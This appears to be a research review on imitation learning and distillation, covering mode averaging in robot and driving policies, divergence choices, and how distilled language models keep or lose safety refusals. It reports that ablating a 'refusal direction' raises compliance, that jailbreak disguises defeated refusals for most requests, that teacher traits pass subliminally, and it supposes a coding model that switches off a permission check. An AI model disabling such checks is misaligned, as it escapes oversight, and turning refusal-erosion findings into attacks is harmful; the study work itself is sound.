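In the racing example from Ke and colleagues, training can only move the centre of the imitator's fixed-width bell curve. Suppose the driver turns the wheel 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half to pass the obstacle. Behavioural cloning then minimizes the average squared distance between the centre and the demonstrated angles. That average is 400 if the centre is straight ahead and 800 if it is 20 degrees to either side, so the imitator drives into the obstacle.

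Letting the curve widen does not solve the problem. The best fit is then centred straight ahead with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. It covers both of the driver's choices, but 38% of the steering angles drawn from it are within 10 degrees of straight ahead, which is dangerous and which the driver never demonstrated.

An uncommon choice can make the imitator's driving worse here without appearing in it. If the driver goes left 90% of the time, the fixed-width curve moves to 16 degrees left. The imitator practically never passes on the right, but the demonstrations of doing so bring its left turns closer to the obstacle.

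Averaging can also remove a careful action. Suppose 95% of drivers roll past a stop sign at 5 miles per hour and 5% come to a full stop. An imitator that predicts the average speed passes the sign at 4.75 miles per hour every time. One that copies the full range of behaviour stops 5% of the time, and one that copies the most common behaviour never stops. When the lawful action is rare, none of these imitators reliably obeys the law.

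### Is one of the demonstrator's ways enough?

Ke and colleagues favour reverse KL because they claim that learning one of the demonstrator's ways is often enough. Besides the three-action problem, they tested it on a three-by-three grid where the demonstrator goes round either side of an undesirable centre square. They computed the divergences exactly for every available policy. Reverse KL was lowest for a policy that kept to one side, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were lowest for policies that blended the two routes. Training by trial and error gave the same pattern.

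Their larger tests, on six simulated robots, are not evidence for or against the claim. The demonstrators were reinforcement learning agents with only one way of moving, and the researchers had to mix some of the true reward into training to make it work reliably. The reverse KL method scored higher than GAIL on three of the robots and about the same on the other three.

Ke and colleagues also limit the claim to cases where the dominant behaviour is the desirable one. Suppose a driver keeps up speed at a blind bend 95% of the time and slows down the other 5%. The reverse KL is 0.05 nats for an imitator that always keeps up speed and 3.0 for one that always slows down, so an imitator that minimises reverse KL and can represent only one of the behaviours will keep up speed.

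A robot may benefit from learning two ways of doing a task even when both work equally well in the demonstrations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* that a new obstacle or a changed workspace can block one way and leave the other open. A robot that has learned only the blocked way will fail, even though its training data included the other.

One way to avoid both averaging behaviours together and dropping the rare ones is to learn a separate policy for each way of doing the task. Zhu, Kaushik and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation-guided Multimodal Policy Generation from Behaviourally Diverse Demonstrations*, divide the possible situations into regions and describe each run by the regions it visits most. An evolutionary search then looks for the best-scoring policy for each description, including descriptions that no demonstrator matched. A developer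 can then pick a policy that meets some constraint, such as keeping out of a certain area. The developer could keep the careful route and leave the reckless one unused, but the search needs a reward that measures success at the task.

### Policies that can represent several actions

Most recent work instead uses a single policy that can represent several separate options. To train a diffusion policy, researchers add random noise to demonstrated actions and train a network to remove it, given what the robot observes. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. In the obstacle example, some starting values should lead to a left turn and others to a right turn, with hardly any leading to something in between. The policy can therefore keep both options without averaging them.

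*Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) introduces D3IL, a set of simulated tasks for measuring how many options these policies keep in practice. In the simplest task, a robot arm has to get past six obstacles from a fixed starting point. There are 24 successful routes, and people demonstrated each of them four times. Behaviour entropy is 0 if a policy always takes the same route and 1 if it takes all 24 equally often. The last column below converts it into the number of equally used routes that would give the same value.

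| Type of policy | Success rate | Behaviour entropy | Equivalent number of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transformer | 83% | 0 | 1 |
| Variational autoencoder | 85% | 0.22 | 2 |
| Transformer that picks among clusters of actions | 75% | 0.84 | 15 |
| Diffusion transformer | 93% | 0.90 | 17 |

The diffusion policy had the highest success rate and the most variety of the four. The deterministic policy did better than the racing example might suggest. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points over six training runs, as five perfect runs and one complete failure would give. In most runs it apparently learned one safe route, perhaps because the arm soon drifts to one side, where the demonstrations are mostly similar.

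Variety was much lower on harder tasks. When the robot had to sort six blocks using camera images, the same kind of diffusion policy succeeded 71% of the time with an entropy of 0.31, equivalent to using two or three of the 20 possible orders. Training on less data also reduced variety. On a box-pushing task, using a quarter of the demonstrations cut entropy by up to 20% for transformers and 44% for simpler networks.

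*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) reports a newer method with higher success and entropy than diffusion-based cloning on four D3IL tasks. The results also show a weakness of entropy as a measure. Cloning had competitive entropy on the third block of a stacking task despite low success on the first two, perhaps because its actions were close to random.

Behaviour entropy is a poor guide to rare behaviour for other reasons too. A policy that never takes one of the 24 routes and uses the other 23 equally scores 0.987, and it would score the same whichever route was missing. Jia and colleagues also deliberately collected about equal numbers of demonstrations of each behaviour. If a demonstrator chose one option 98% of the time and another 2%, a perfect imitator would score only 0.14, while a policy that chose each option equally often would score 1.

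### Why the same scene often produces the same action

Later studies found that policies able to represent several options often use only one in any given situation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, with regression policies, which predict a single action. Earlier comparisons had often used different networks for the two kinds. When both used the same networks, regression did about as well as flow on most of the 28 benchmarks, and flow was clearly better on only a handful of tasks that need high precision.

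They then looked for separate clusters of actions where these seemed most likely, such as when a robot can push a T-shaped block equally well from the left or the right. The flow policy's actions formed a single cluster. They also replaced each action with the average of 64 samples from the policy. This average would have been useless if the samples had been split between left and right, but performance fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on the T-shaped block and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task.

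The likely reason is that demonstrations are sparse compared with the number of possible observations. Two camera images are almost never identical, so each one comes with a single recorded action. A network can fit such data by going left in one scene and right in a slightly different one, without learning that both were possible. Pan and colleagues confirmed that when the data contain two behaviours for the same state, flow learns both, whereas regression produces an action between them. The crash in the racing example can therefore happen, but common robot benchmarks seldom create the conditions for it.

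A policy of this kind can reproduce a demonstrator's overall mix of behaviour. In a simulated kitchen, regression and flow policies completed the tasks in a similar variety of orders over 1,000 runs. But matching the overall mix may not be enough for a rare behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator pauses in 2% of 1,000 recorded scenes. An imitator that memorizes one action per scene will pause in those 20 scenes and never in the other 980. If the demonstrator was responding to a visible hazard, that may be roughly what a developer wants. If the pauses were random, the imitator has linked them to irrelevant details and will repeat the same action every time it sees the same scene.

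#### Asking the demonstrator again from the same state

One remedy is to record several actions for the same observation. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial task with four equally common kinds of valid action. They trained each diffusion policy on 1,000 examples: 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 with ten each, or 10 with 100 each.

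All three policies mostly memorized their data. The first produced only one kind of action at each observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped. The third produced all four kinds about equally often. With 100,000 examples, one action per observation worked as well as the alternatives, because the policy had begun to generalize from neighbouring observations. Repeated queries therefore seem to help only when data is sparse, but Chew Chia and colleagues think diffusion policies for robots typically work with data about that sparse.

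They also tested the idea on a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck. At a random tenth of the time steps, they sampled ten actions from the demonstrator, a planning program, in the same state. With the same number of training examples, the resulting policy matched the demonstrator more closely than an ordinary clone did, and it improved more when a search could choose among its proposals. Methods that added variety without sampling the demonstrator again, including posterior behavioural cloning, did less well.

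Collecting the data for this method took about 30 times as much computation as usual, and the demonstrator has to be able to act repeatedly from the same state. A planner or a person in a simulator can do that, but a driver on a real road cannot.

Repeated queries also help less with rare choices than with common ones. For the demonstrator who pauses 2% of the time, ten queries at each of 100 observations would yield about 20 pauses, spread over about 18 observations. A policy that memorized this data would pause about 11% of the time at those 18 observations and never at the other 82. Learning a 2% rate at a single observation takes hundreds of queries, unless the policy can generalize across observations.

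#### Collapse with perfectly balanced data

Sparse data may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion policies on demonstrations balanced with mirror images, so that every training batch in simulation contained each behaviour equally often. In one task, a T-shaped block starts facing exactly the wrong way, and the robot can turn it clockwise or anticlockwise. Across ten training runs, the policies turned the block in their more frequent direction 97.6% of the time on average. Eight of the ten never turned it the other way in 50 attempts, and the more frequent direction differed between runs.

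The fault came from what the network had learned, not from diffusion itself. When the researchers calculated the noise removal directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, both directions appeared about equally often. Ordinary training pairs each action with random noise. Robot actions have few dimensions, so noisy versions of a clockwise push and an anticlockwise push look alike, and the network learns to predict something in between. It then has to separate the two as the noise decreases. At the noise level where the two begin to separate, the trained network responded to the difference only 5.6% as strongly as the direct calculation did.

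Zhang and colleagues address this by pairing each action in a batch with noise that already resembles it, so each behaviour gets its own region of starting values. The table shows how often policies used their least common behaviour. Each behaviour made up about half of the demonstrations in the first three tasks and the last two, and about a quarter in the others.

| Task | Least common behaviour, ordinary training | With matched noise | Success, ordinary training | With matched noise |
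|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn T-shaped block | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2%* | 95.4%* |
| Stack blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place shoe | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR code | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Real humanoid, fruit onto plate | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Real humanoid, can into bin | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

*Share of the target area that the block covers.

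The humanoid results are rough because they come from a single training run per method and no more than 20 attempts each. In the two tasks with four behaviours, much of the fall in success came from the restored behaviour. In the QR code task, the robot succeeded in only 40% of the attempts that used that behaviour. Performing something like an emergency manoeuvre badly could be worse than never attempting it.

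Starting to match the noise earlier in training left a weaker preference for one direction. On the T-shaped block, the preferred direction was at 65% when matching started at epoch 50 and 77% when it started at epoch 100. This fits the earlier finding that longer training can remove behaviours a policy had at first.

Zhang and colleagues balanced all their demonstrations, so they did not test what happens to a behaviour that makes up 2% of the data. But if ordinary training can reduce a behaviour from half of the demonstrations to 2.4% of attempts, a diffusion policy may lose rare choices even though it can represent them.

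### Recovery from the imitator's own mistakes

Recovery actions, such as regrasping a slipping object or steering back into a lane, are usually rare in demonstrations because a skilled demonstrator seldom needs them. The imitator makes more mistakes, so it needs to recover more often than the demonstrator did.

This may help to explain why adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL did so much better than behavioural cloning with few demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues set out two possible reasons. The methods might benefit from mode-seeking divergences, or from comparing the situations that the imitator reaches as well as its actions. Their own variant, FAIRL, separates the two, because it compares situations but uses forward KL, as cloning does. They trained all three methods on demonstrations from reinforcement learning agents that controlled four simulated robots. These are the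 average scores with 32 demonstrations, along with those for DAgger, in which the demonstrator chooses actions for situations the imitator has reached:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL (reverse KL) | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

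FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, so the direction of the KL divergence cannot explain most of the gap. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the main advantage comes from matching the situations the demonstrator encounters. An imitator that practises and loses reward for straying from those situations can learn to return to them, even if nobody showed it how. DAgger's similar scores fit this explanation. The experiment did not test whether mode-seeking helps when a demonstrator has several ways of acting, which Ghasemipour and colleagues note would require such demonstrators.

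Pan and colleagues found something similar when they studied why flow does better on precise tasks. Flow and regression had the same error on held-out demonstrations, so flow was not copying the demonstrator more accurately, but it was better at producing plausible actions for observations unlike those in the data. A simple two-step policy that predicts an action and then refines it, with noise added in training, matched flow without learning a distribution of actions.

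The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On LIBERO-10, the hardest of four groups of test tasks, regression succeeded 78.0% of the time, flow 81.6% and the two-step policy 82.2%. In these tests, handling unfamiliar situations well seems to have mattered more than keeping several possible actions available. But success rates do not measure how often a policy makes any particular recovery.

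### Driving in rare dangerous scenes

Dangerous scenes are rare even in large driving logs. In the Waymo-led study *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving in San Francisco. To find difficult scenes, they used a classifier that predicts whether an existing planner would have a collision or near miss in a ten-second segment. They then tested the policies in simulation on scenes of varying difficulty.

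Policies trained by imitation alone did well in easy scenes but much worse in hard ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of such scenes in the data, and to the fact that imitation contains no explicit information about what is dangerous. They combined two goals in training:

expected total reward + λ × average log q(demonstrated action).

The second term is behavioural cloning, weighted by λ. The reward is zero in ordinary driving and negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Both terms guide the policy where demonstrations are plentiful, but mainly the reward does in unfamiliar situations.

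On the hardest scenes, combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to 38% fewer failures than imitation alone and 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. The policy trained only by reinforcement learning also swerved more and accelerated abruptly, because the simple reward does not describe normal driving.

All the methods performed best when trained on the hardest 10% of segments. Cloning performed significantly worse when trained on only the hardest 1% than when trained on all the data, while the combined method still performed well. More emphasis on rare scenes can therefore help an imitator, but only if it still has enough examples to learn normal driving.

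This kind of reward can also solve the racing example, as long as the penalty for hitting the obstacle outweighs the larger squared error of steering to one side. If λ is too high, the imitator goes back to driving into the obstacle.

The evidence has some gaps. Lu and colleagues used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity, but some scenes may be hard for any planner however much data it has. The other simulated road users replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car. Only collisions and leaving the road counted as failures, so a policy that rolled through every stop sign without hitting anything would have had no failures. The reward did not penalise this, so the policy would have had to learn to stop from the drivers.

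## Whether a distilled language model keeps its refusals

An imitator that starts untrained can learn to stop only if the demonstrations include stopping. But a student model often refuses some requests before distillation begins, because developers have trained it to. Studies of refusals after distillation therefore tend to mix the question of whether the student acquires the teacher's refusals with the question of whether it keeps its own.

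If a teacher refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and its student refuses 80% before distillation and 85% after, distillation has closed a third of the gap between them. If the student had started at 90%, the same 85% would be a loss, even though the teacher refuses more often than the student did before or after. Measuring the refusal rate only after distillation therefore doesn't show whether the student gained or lost refusals.

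Most studies report the share of harmful requests that a model answers, rather than the share it refuses. Researchers usually call this the attack success rate, even when the requests are plainly worded. The rest of this section uses the term "compliance rate" instead.

### Losing refusals to harmless training data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested whether students keep their refusals when the training data contain no harmful requests. They used three teacher-student pairs: Llama (8 and 3 billion parameters), Gemma (9 and 2 billion) and Qwen (7 and 3 billion). All the models already followed instructions and refused many harmful requests. The training data were about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers. The loss was half log loss on those answers and half forward KL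 between teacher and student.

This loss has no term for dangerous requests. Refusals can change only because the same weights produce both the refusals and the harmless answers. The table gives percentage compliance rates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests with automatic judges. The middle column is for students trained on the same reference answers without a teacher.

| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
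|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

All three students refused fewer harmful requests after distillation, but the teacher was not always the cause. In three of the six comparisons (Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on both tests), fine-tuning without a teacher reduced refusals slightly more than distillation did. In the other three, distillation reduced them more, especially for Llama on HarmBench, where compliance more than tripled.

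The size of Llama's increase on HarmBench depends on the test and the prompt format, though. On the other three tests, the same student's compliance rose by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points. When the researchers removed the markers for the beginning and end of turns from the HarmBench prompts, the student's compliance rate was 26% instead of 40%, and the original model's was 16% instead of 12%. Distillation can clearly make a student refuse less often, but the jump from 12% to 40% is a poor estimate of the usual effect.

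The students may also have lost some refusals by successfully imitating their teachers. Budathoki and colleagues describe the teachers as instruction-tuned in one place and fine-tuned in another. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the larger Gemma model, and its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 12% to 46%. If the Gemma teacher had similar training, its student could have reached 51% compliance largely by copying a teacher that had already lost many of its refusals.

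### What the prompt format changes

The students in the table trained on prompts in chat format, in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Budathoki and colleagues repeated the distillation with the same instructions in plain text without these markers, but again tested the students in chat format. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench then rose only to 19%, and Qwen's rates barely changed, but Llama's HarmBench rate still rose to 30%.

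One suggested way to preserve refusals is to train the student in plain format, but students trained that way also learned less of the task. Llama's score for similarity to reference answers rose by 4.9 points with plain format and by 9.2 with chat format, and the gap between formats was larger for the other two students.

Training in the plain format may also shift some of the loss of refusals to prompts that the main tests don't cover. On plain-format SORRY-Bench prompts, the plain-format students' compliance rates were 51% for Llama, 41% for Gemma and 58% for Qwen, compared with 35%, 20% and 45% for the original models. So these students had lost refusals mostly in the format they trained on. A company that distils in plain text and then lets developers send plain-text prompts would get little of the protection.

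In another test, the teacher and student saw the same instruction in different formats. For both Llama and Gemma, compliance stayed within about 2.3 points of the original student's rate, whether the teacher or the student had the chat format. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main driver, but their figures point more to whether the formats match. With a plain-text teacher, a Gemma student complied slightly less often when it had the chat format than when it also had plain text. Budathoki and colleagues don't report how well the mismatched students learned the task, so these students may have kept their refusals because they learned little from the teacher.

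The researchers also looked for the change inside the models. They computed each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, before and after distillation. A cosine similarity of 1 between the two means that the direction did not change. With plain text, the similarity was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three students. With chat format, it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama.

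This direction affects refusals. Removing it from the chat-format students raised compliance on 40 harmful prompts from 25% to 63% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. But the size of a student's shift doesn't predict how many refusals the student has lost, since Llama had the smallest shift of the three and the largest increase on HarmBench.

### When safe examples make a student less safe

Adding refusals to the training data doesn't guarantee that the student will refuse more. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned five reasoning models on SafeChain, a public set of 40,000 harmful and harmless prompts with safe answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. These are the average compliance rates, in per cent, on three tests of harmful requests:

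| Student | Before | After training on the teacher's safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 73.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 65.9 | 46.7 |
| R1-Distill, 8 billion | 54.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 49.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.3 | 34.0 |

The four students that complied with harmful requests most often before training became safer, and the one that complied least became less safe. The students' compliance rates ranged from 27% to 73% before training and from 34% to 51% after it. On HarmBench alone, the least compliant student's rate rose from 36% to 49%. This pattern would make sense if imitation pulls every student towards the level of caution in the examples, so that less cautious students acquire refusals and more cautious ones lose some. Five models are too few to establish this, and the largest Qwen model did improve on one of the three tests.

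The style of the answers may matter as well. In *ThinkSafe*, an earlier method that Fu and colleagues reproduced, developers instruct the student to refuse harmful requests, then train it to give its own refusals without the instruction. After this training, the largest Qwen model complied with only 1.1% of harmful requests. Fu and colleagues argue that training on another model's reasoning pushes the student towards text it would not naturally write. But the two sets of answers also differ in content. The *ThinkSafe* student was told to refuse, whereas a safe answer from another model can discuss a harmful request without giving dangerous details.

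### Learning refusals from a copy of itself

Fu and colleagues' method, OPSA, trains the student on answers it writes itself instead of fixed answers. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction. It is told to refuse when the prompt is harmful, and to help and not refuse when the prompt is harmless. The student sees only the prompt. At every token of its answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is an unusual test of acquisition, because the student learns to do without an instruction what it could already do with one.

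On 500 answers to harmful prompts, the divergence between the two copies peaked within the first ten tokens and had faded by about the thirtieth. We would expect this pattern if the first few tokens usually determine whether the model refuses.

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) refines this method. It found that about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence between student and teacher, but 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. Many were punctuation or matters of style, and at some the student and teacher agreed on the most likely word. *EOPSA* therefore trains the student only on the tokens, about 2% of the total, where the teacher's preferred word differs from the student's and signals a turn towards caution, such as "but", "check" or "illegal".

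The researchers compared three ways of choosing 2% of the tokens to train on. Students gave safe responses to 80% of harmful requests when the tokens were chosen at random, 85% when they were the tokens where student and teacher diverged most, and 90% when the researchers chose them by meaning. A large divergence is therefore only a rough sign that a token matters for refusal, and a small average divergence is poor evidence that the student has kept its refusals.

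The selected tokens can also make a student more cautious than its teacher. The 1.7-billion-parameter student's safety gain over the original model was 37% larger than the teacher's, though the difference was only 3% for a 4-billion-parameter student. A perfect imitator would match the teacher's caution, but Liu and colleagues' loss copies the teacher mainly where it is turning towards caution, so the student can learn to refuse more than the teacher does. Because the filter depends on what a word means, the loss also treats careful stops differently from shortcuts, which an ordinary divergence does not.

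The method works less well when the student has already written a long harmful opening. The instructed copy is then less likely to turn the answer back into a refusal, and training on its probabilities may teach the student to continue. For this reason, Liu and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens early in training and allowed up to 1,024 once the instructed copy could turn at least three-quarters of the openings back into refusals.

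### Forward or reverse KL?

Four studies compared how different divergences affect refusals, and they reached different conclusions. When Budathoki and colleagues replaced forward KL with reverse KL in chat format, compliance with harmful requests fell by 0.6 to 13 points for all three students on both tests, and the students' usefulness scores rose slightly. In plain format, the only large difference was for Llama on HarmBench, where compliance was 30% with forward KL and 13% with reverse KL.

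In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found reverse KL safest. Their method addresses models that refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a less common language. The student sees the request in Bengali, for example. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also sees the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. They trained on four languages and tested on ten.

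Fu and colleagues found that forward KL led to the fewest harmful answers. Liu and colleagues also found forward KL best for average safety and reasoning, ahead of reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and a method that scores only the tokens the student samples. The table shows rates from the first three studies in per cent, and lower is better in every row.

| Student | What the teacher had in addition | Measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL | In between |
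|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | Nothing | HarmBench compliance | 39.8 | 26.6 | 26.4 (both added) |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Nothing | SORRY-Bench compliance | 51.4 | 41.3 | 38.1 (both added) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | English version, reasoning instruction | Failures on MultiJail | 12.8 | 10.0 | 10.9 (Jensen–Shannon) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | English version, reasoning instruction | Failures on PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 (Jensen–Shannon) |
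| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Order to refuse or to help | Compliance, three tests | 11.8 | 13.6 | 15.4 (even mix) |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Order to refuse or to help | Needless refusals, two tests | 10.3 | 8.5 | 6.4 (even mix) |

#### Explanations that don't fit

Who wrote the training text does not fully explain why studies disagree about whether a distilled model keeps its refusals. The three self-distillation studies all ran their comparisons on the student's own answers, yet they disagree. Budathoki and colleagues used fixed answers and agree with Qin and colleagues.

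Another guess is that the outcome depends on how rare refusals are. Reverse KL tends to drop what the teacher does rarely. Refusals are rare across all requests, but these teachers mostly refuse dangerous prompts, so compliance is the rare response there, and dropping it would make the student safer. This would explain the result of Qin and colleagues, who trained on harmful requests. But Liu and colleagues also trained on harmful requests, with a teacher primed to refuse, and forward KL did better.

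#### Explanations that might

Forward KL did better in the two studies where the teacher was explicitly told to refuse, and reverse KL did better in the two where it was not. A plausible reason is that a teacher told to refuse seldom complies, so forward KL has little compliance to copy. A teacher that is only shown the English version of a harmful request will sometimes answer it, as the original Qwen3 model did on about 14% of the English prompts in one test. Forward KL preserves those answers better than reverse KL does.

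A related possibility is that the result depends on how far the student is from the teacher. Suppose the first token decides between refusing and complying, and the teacher refuses with probability 99%. The slope formulas for the two divergences then give the strength with which each pushes the student towards refusing:

| Student's chance of refusing | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
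|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Reverse KL pushes harder than forward KL on a student that already refuses more than about one time in six. Below that rate, forward KL pushes harder, by a factor of almost 100 in the table's last row. The 0.6-billion-parameter student of Fu and colleagues complied with 66% of harmful requests at the start, while the larger models of Qin and colleagues failed on only about a fifth. Liu and colleagues train only at positions where the student's most likely token differs from the teacher's, which selects cases where the student gives the teacher's token a lower probability.

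This fits the three self-distillation studies, but starting rates are averages over prompts. A model that fails on 20% of requests might refuse the other 80% almost every time and that 20% almost never. The requests where it needs to change would then be at the bottom of the table, where forward KL should work better. The calculation also doesn't apply to the study by Budathoki and colleagues, whose training prompts didn't push the students towards or away from refusing under either divergence. Reverse KL may have changed their students less, though they didn't measure that.

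None of the four studies varied the teacher's instructions and the divergence together, so they can't separate these explanations. When Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English version, and trained with reverse KL, the Llama student failed on 11.6% of harmful requests rather than 2.0%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 48 to 19. This may be because reverse KL works badly with a teacher that assigns low probability to nearly everything the student writes, but they did not try forward KL with the same teacher.

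The instruction can matter more than the direction of KL. Fu and colleagues tried several instructions to refuse on the same small Qwen model, using 96 harmful prompts. The student complied with 73% of HarmBench requests on average after training with a weak instruction, and 5% after training with a strict one. The three divergences they compared in their main set-up differed by 3.3 points on that test.

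### How researchers count refusals

Some differences between divergences are small enough for the method of counting failures to matter. Qin and colleagues count unusable answers as failures along with harmful ones. Their Qwen3 student trained with reverse KL failed on 68% of one test in Swahili, but 61 points came from answers that made no sense and under 7 from unsafe ones. Nonsensical Swahili answers therefore contribute about 6 points to the student's average failure rate of 10.0% across ten languages. Reverse KL's 2.8-point advantage over forward KL on that test could come from slightly better Swahili. Their result for Llama is easier to interpret because it produced few unusable answers. On a test with 5,000 answers, it failed on about 192 when trained with forward KL and 89 with reverse KL.

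The judges are language models, and their verdicts often differ. Qin and colleagues had three of them rate the same 280,000 answers. Of the answers that received three valid verdicts, 13% had a two-to-one split. In one test, the Qwen3 student's failure rate was 7.6%, 4.2% or 4.5%, depending on the judge. That 3.4-point spread is larger than the 1.9-point difference between forward and reverse KL on the same test.

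A low average success rate can also hide how many requests a determined user could get answered. Fu and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 159 harmful requests, each wrapped in many disguises that people had written to get past refusals. The attempts succeeded 0.7% of the time, but at least one disguise worked for 62% of the requests. *ThinkSafe* had a similar average, 1.4%, but at least one disguise worked for 91% of the requests.

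### Needless refusals

A student can also learn to refuse too much. Tests for this use harmless prompts, often ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A total count of refusals won't reveal the problem. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a student that answers it and refuses one harmless request instead has the same refusal rate as a student that gets all of them right.

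The comparison by Fu and colleagues shows why both errors need measuring. Forward KL reduced harmful answers by 3.6 points relative to the even mix and raised needless refusals by 3.8. The sum of the two error rates was 22.1 for forward KL, 22.0 for reverse KL and 21.8 for the mix. The choice of divergence seems to have changed how often the student refused overall, with little effect on how well it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Oddly, the mix did not fall between forward and reverse KL on either measure, though one would expect it to if the direction of KL had a steady effect. Each variant had only one training run, so chance may explain some of this.

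Whether switching from the mix to forward KL is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If 1,000 of a million requests were dangerous, the switch would prevent about 36 harmful answers and add about 38,000 needless refusals, or more than 1,000 for each harmful answer prevented. In practice the ratio would be lower, because most ordinary requests sound less suspicious than test prompts. The switch could still be worthwhile if the harm prevented were as serious as a mass killing, but not if it were only rudeness. Fu and colleagues used three tests for harmful answers and two for needless refusals, so their combined safety score gives harmful answers three-fifths of the weight. Forward KL scores best with those weights, but the mix, which they chose, scores best if the two errors count equally.

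The trade-off between answering harmful requests and failing to help with harmless ones isn't fixed, because better methods can reduce both errors. Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which originally gave safe responses to 54% of harmful requests and failed to help fully with 0.2% of harmless ones. After fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safe answers, the model responded safely to 88% of harmful requests but failed to help fully with 23% of harmless ones. With their own method, the figures were 91% and 6%. On a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, though, their method raised the share of harmless requests the model failed to help with from 1.4% to 15%.

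The proportion of harmless prompts in training may matter more than the divergence. Fu and colleagues held the number of harmful prompts at 96 and varied the number of harmless ones from 96 to 960. With the strictest instruction to refuse, the smallest Qwen3 model refused an average of 24% of everyday harmless requests after training, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across the training runs. The same model trained on the full 40,000 prompts refused 8%.

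## Whether a teacher's rare bad habits reach the student

Distillation can also pass on habits the developer never wanted. Suppose the teacher is the coding demonstrator, which switches off the permission check in 1% of blocked updates. The student may learn to do the same, depending partly on whether it trains on text the teacher wrote or on the teacher's full probabilities.

### What sampled text leaves out

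If a teacher responds to blocked updates with a shortcut 1% of the time, a hundred sampled answers may not contain a single shortcut. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities sees that 1% every time, even when the teacher did something else.

The teacher's full probabilities are also incomplete, because they cover only the next token at each point in the text. If the teacher could have started a shortcut but didn't, the student learns how likely that start was but not how the teacher would have continued.

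With unlimited text, training on the teacher's full probabilities and training only on its sampled text should produce the same student, because the two losses have the same optimum. Chen, Ding and colleagues tested how much text that takes in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). They gave a teacher a liking for a particular animal by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The teacher then wrote number sequences that never mentioned the animal, and the researchers trained a vector for the student on those sequences. The student's vector matched the teacher's almost exactly after a few hundred sequences when trained on full probabilities, but fell well short even after tens of thousands when trained on the sampled numbers alone.

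The sequences therefore contained the necessary information, but sampling noise obscured it. Components of the vector differ in how strongly they affect the teacher's output. If s measures that strength, the training signal for a component is proportional to s, and the noise from N sampled tokens has a variance of about s/N. Recovering the component means dividing by s, which gradient descent does gradually over many steps. The remaining error then has a variance of about 1/(sN), so a component with a hundredth of the effect needs 100 times as much data for the same accuracy. A habit that hardly shows in the teacher's text probably depends on weak components, although a real student adjusts millions of weights rather than one vector.

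### Refusing on a hidden cue

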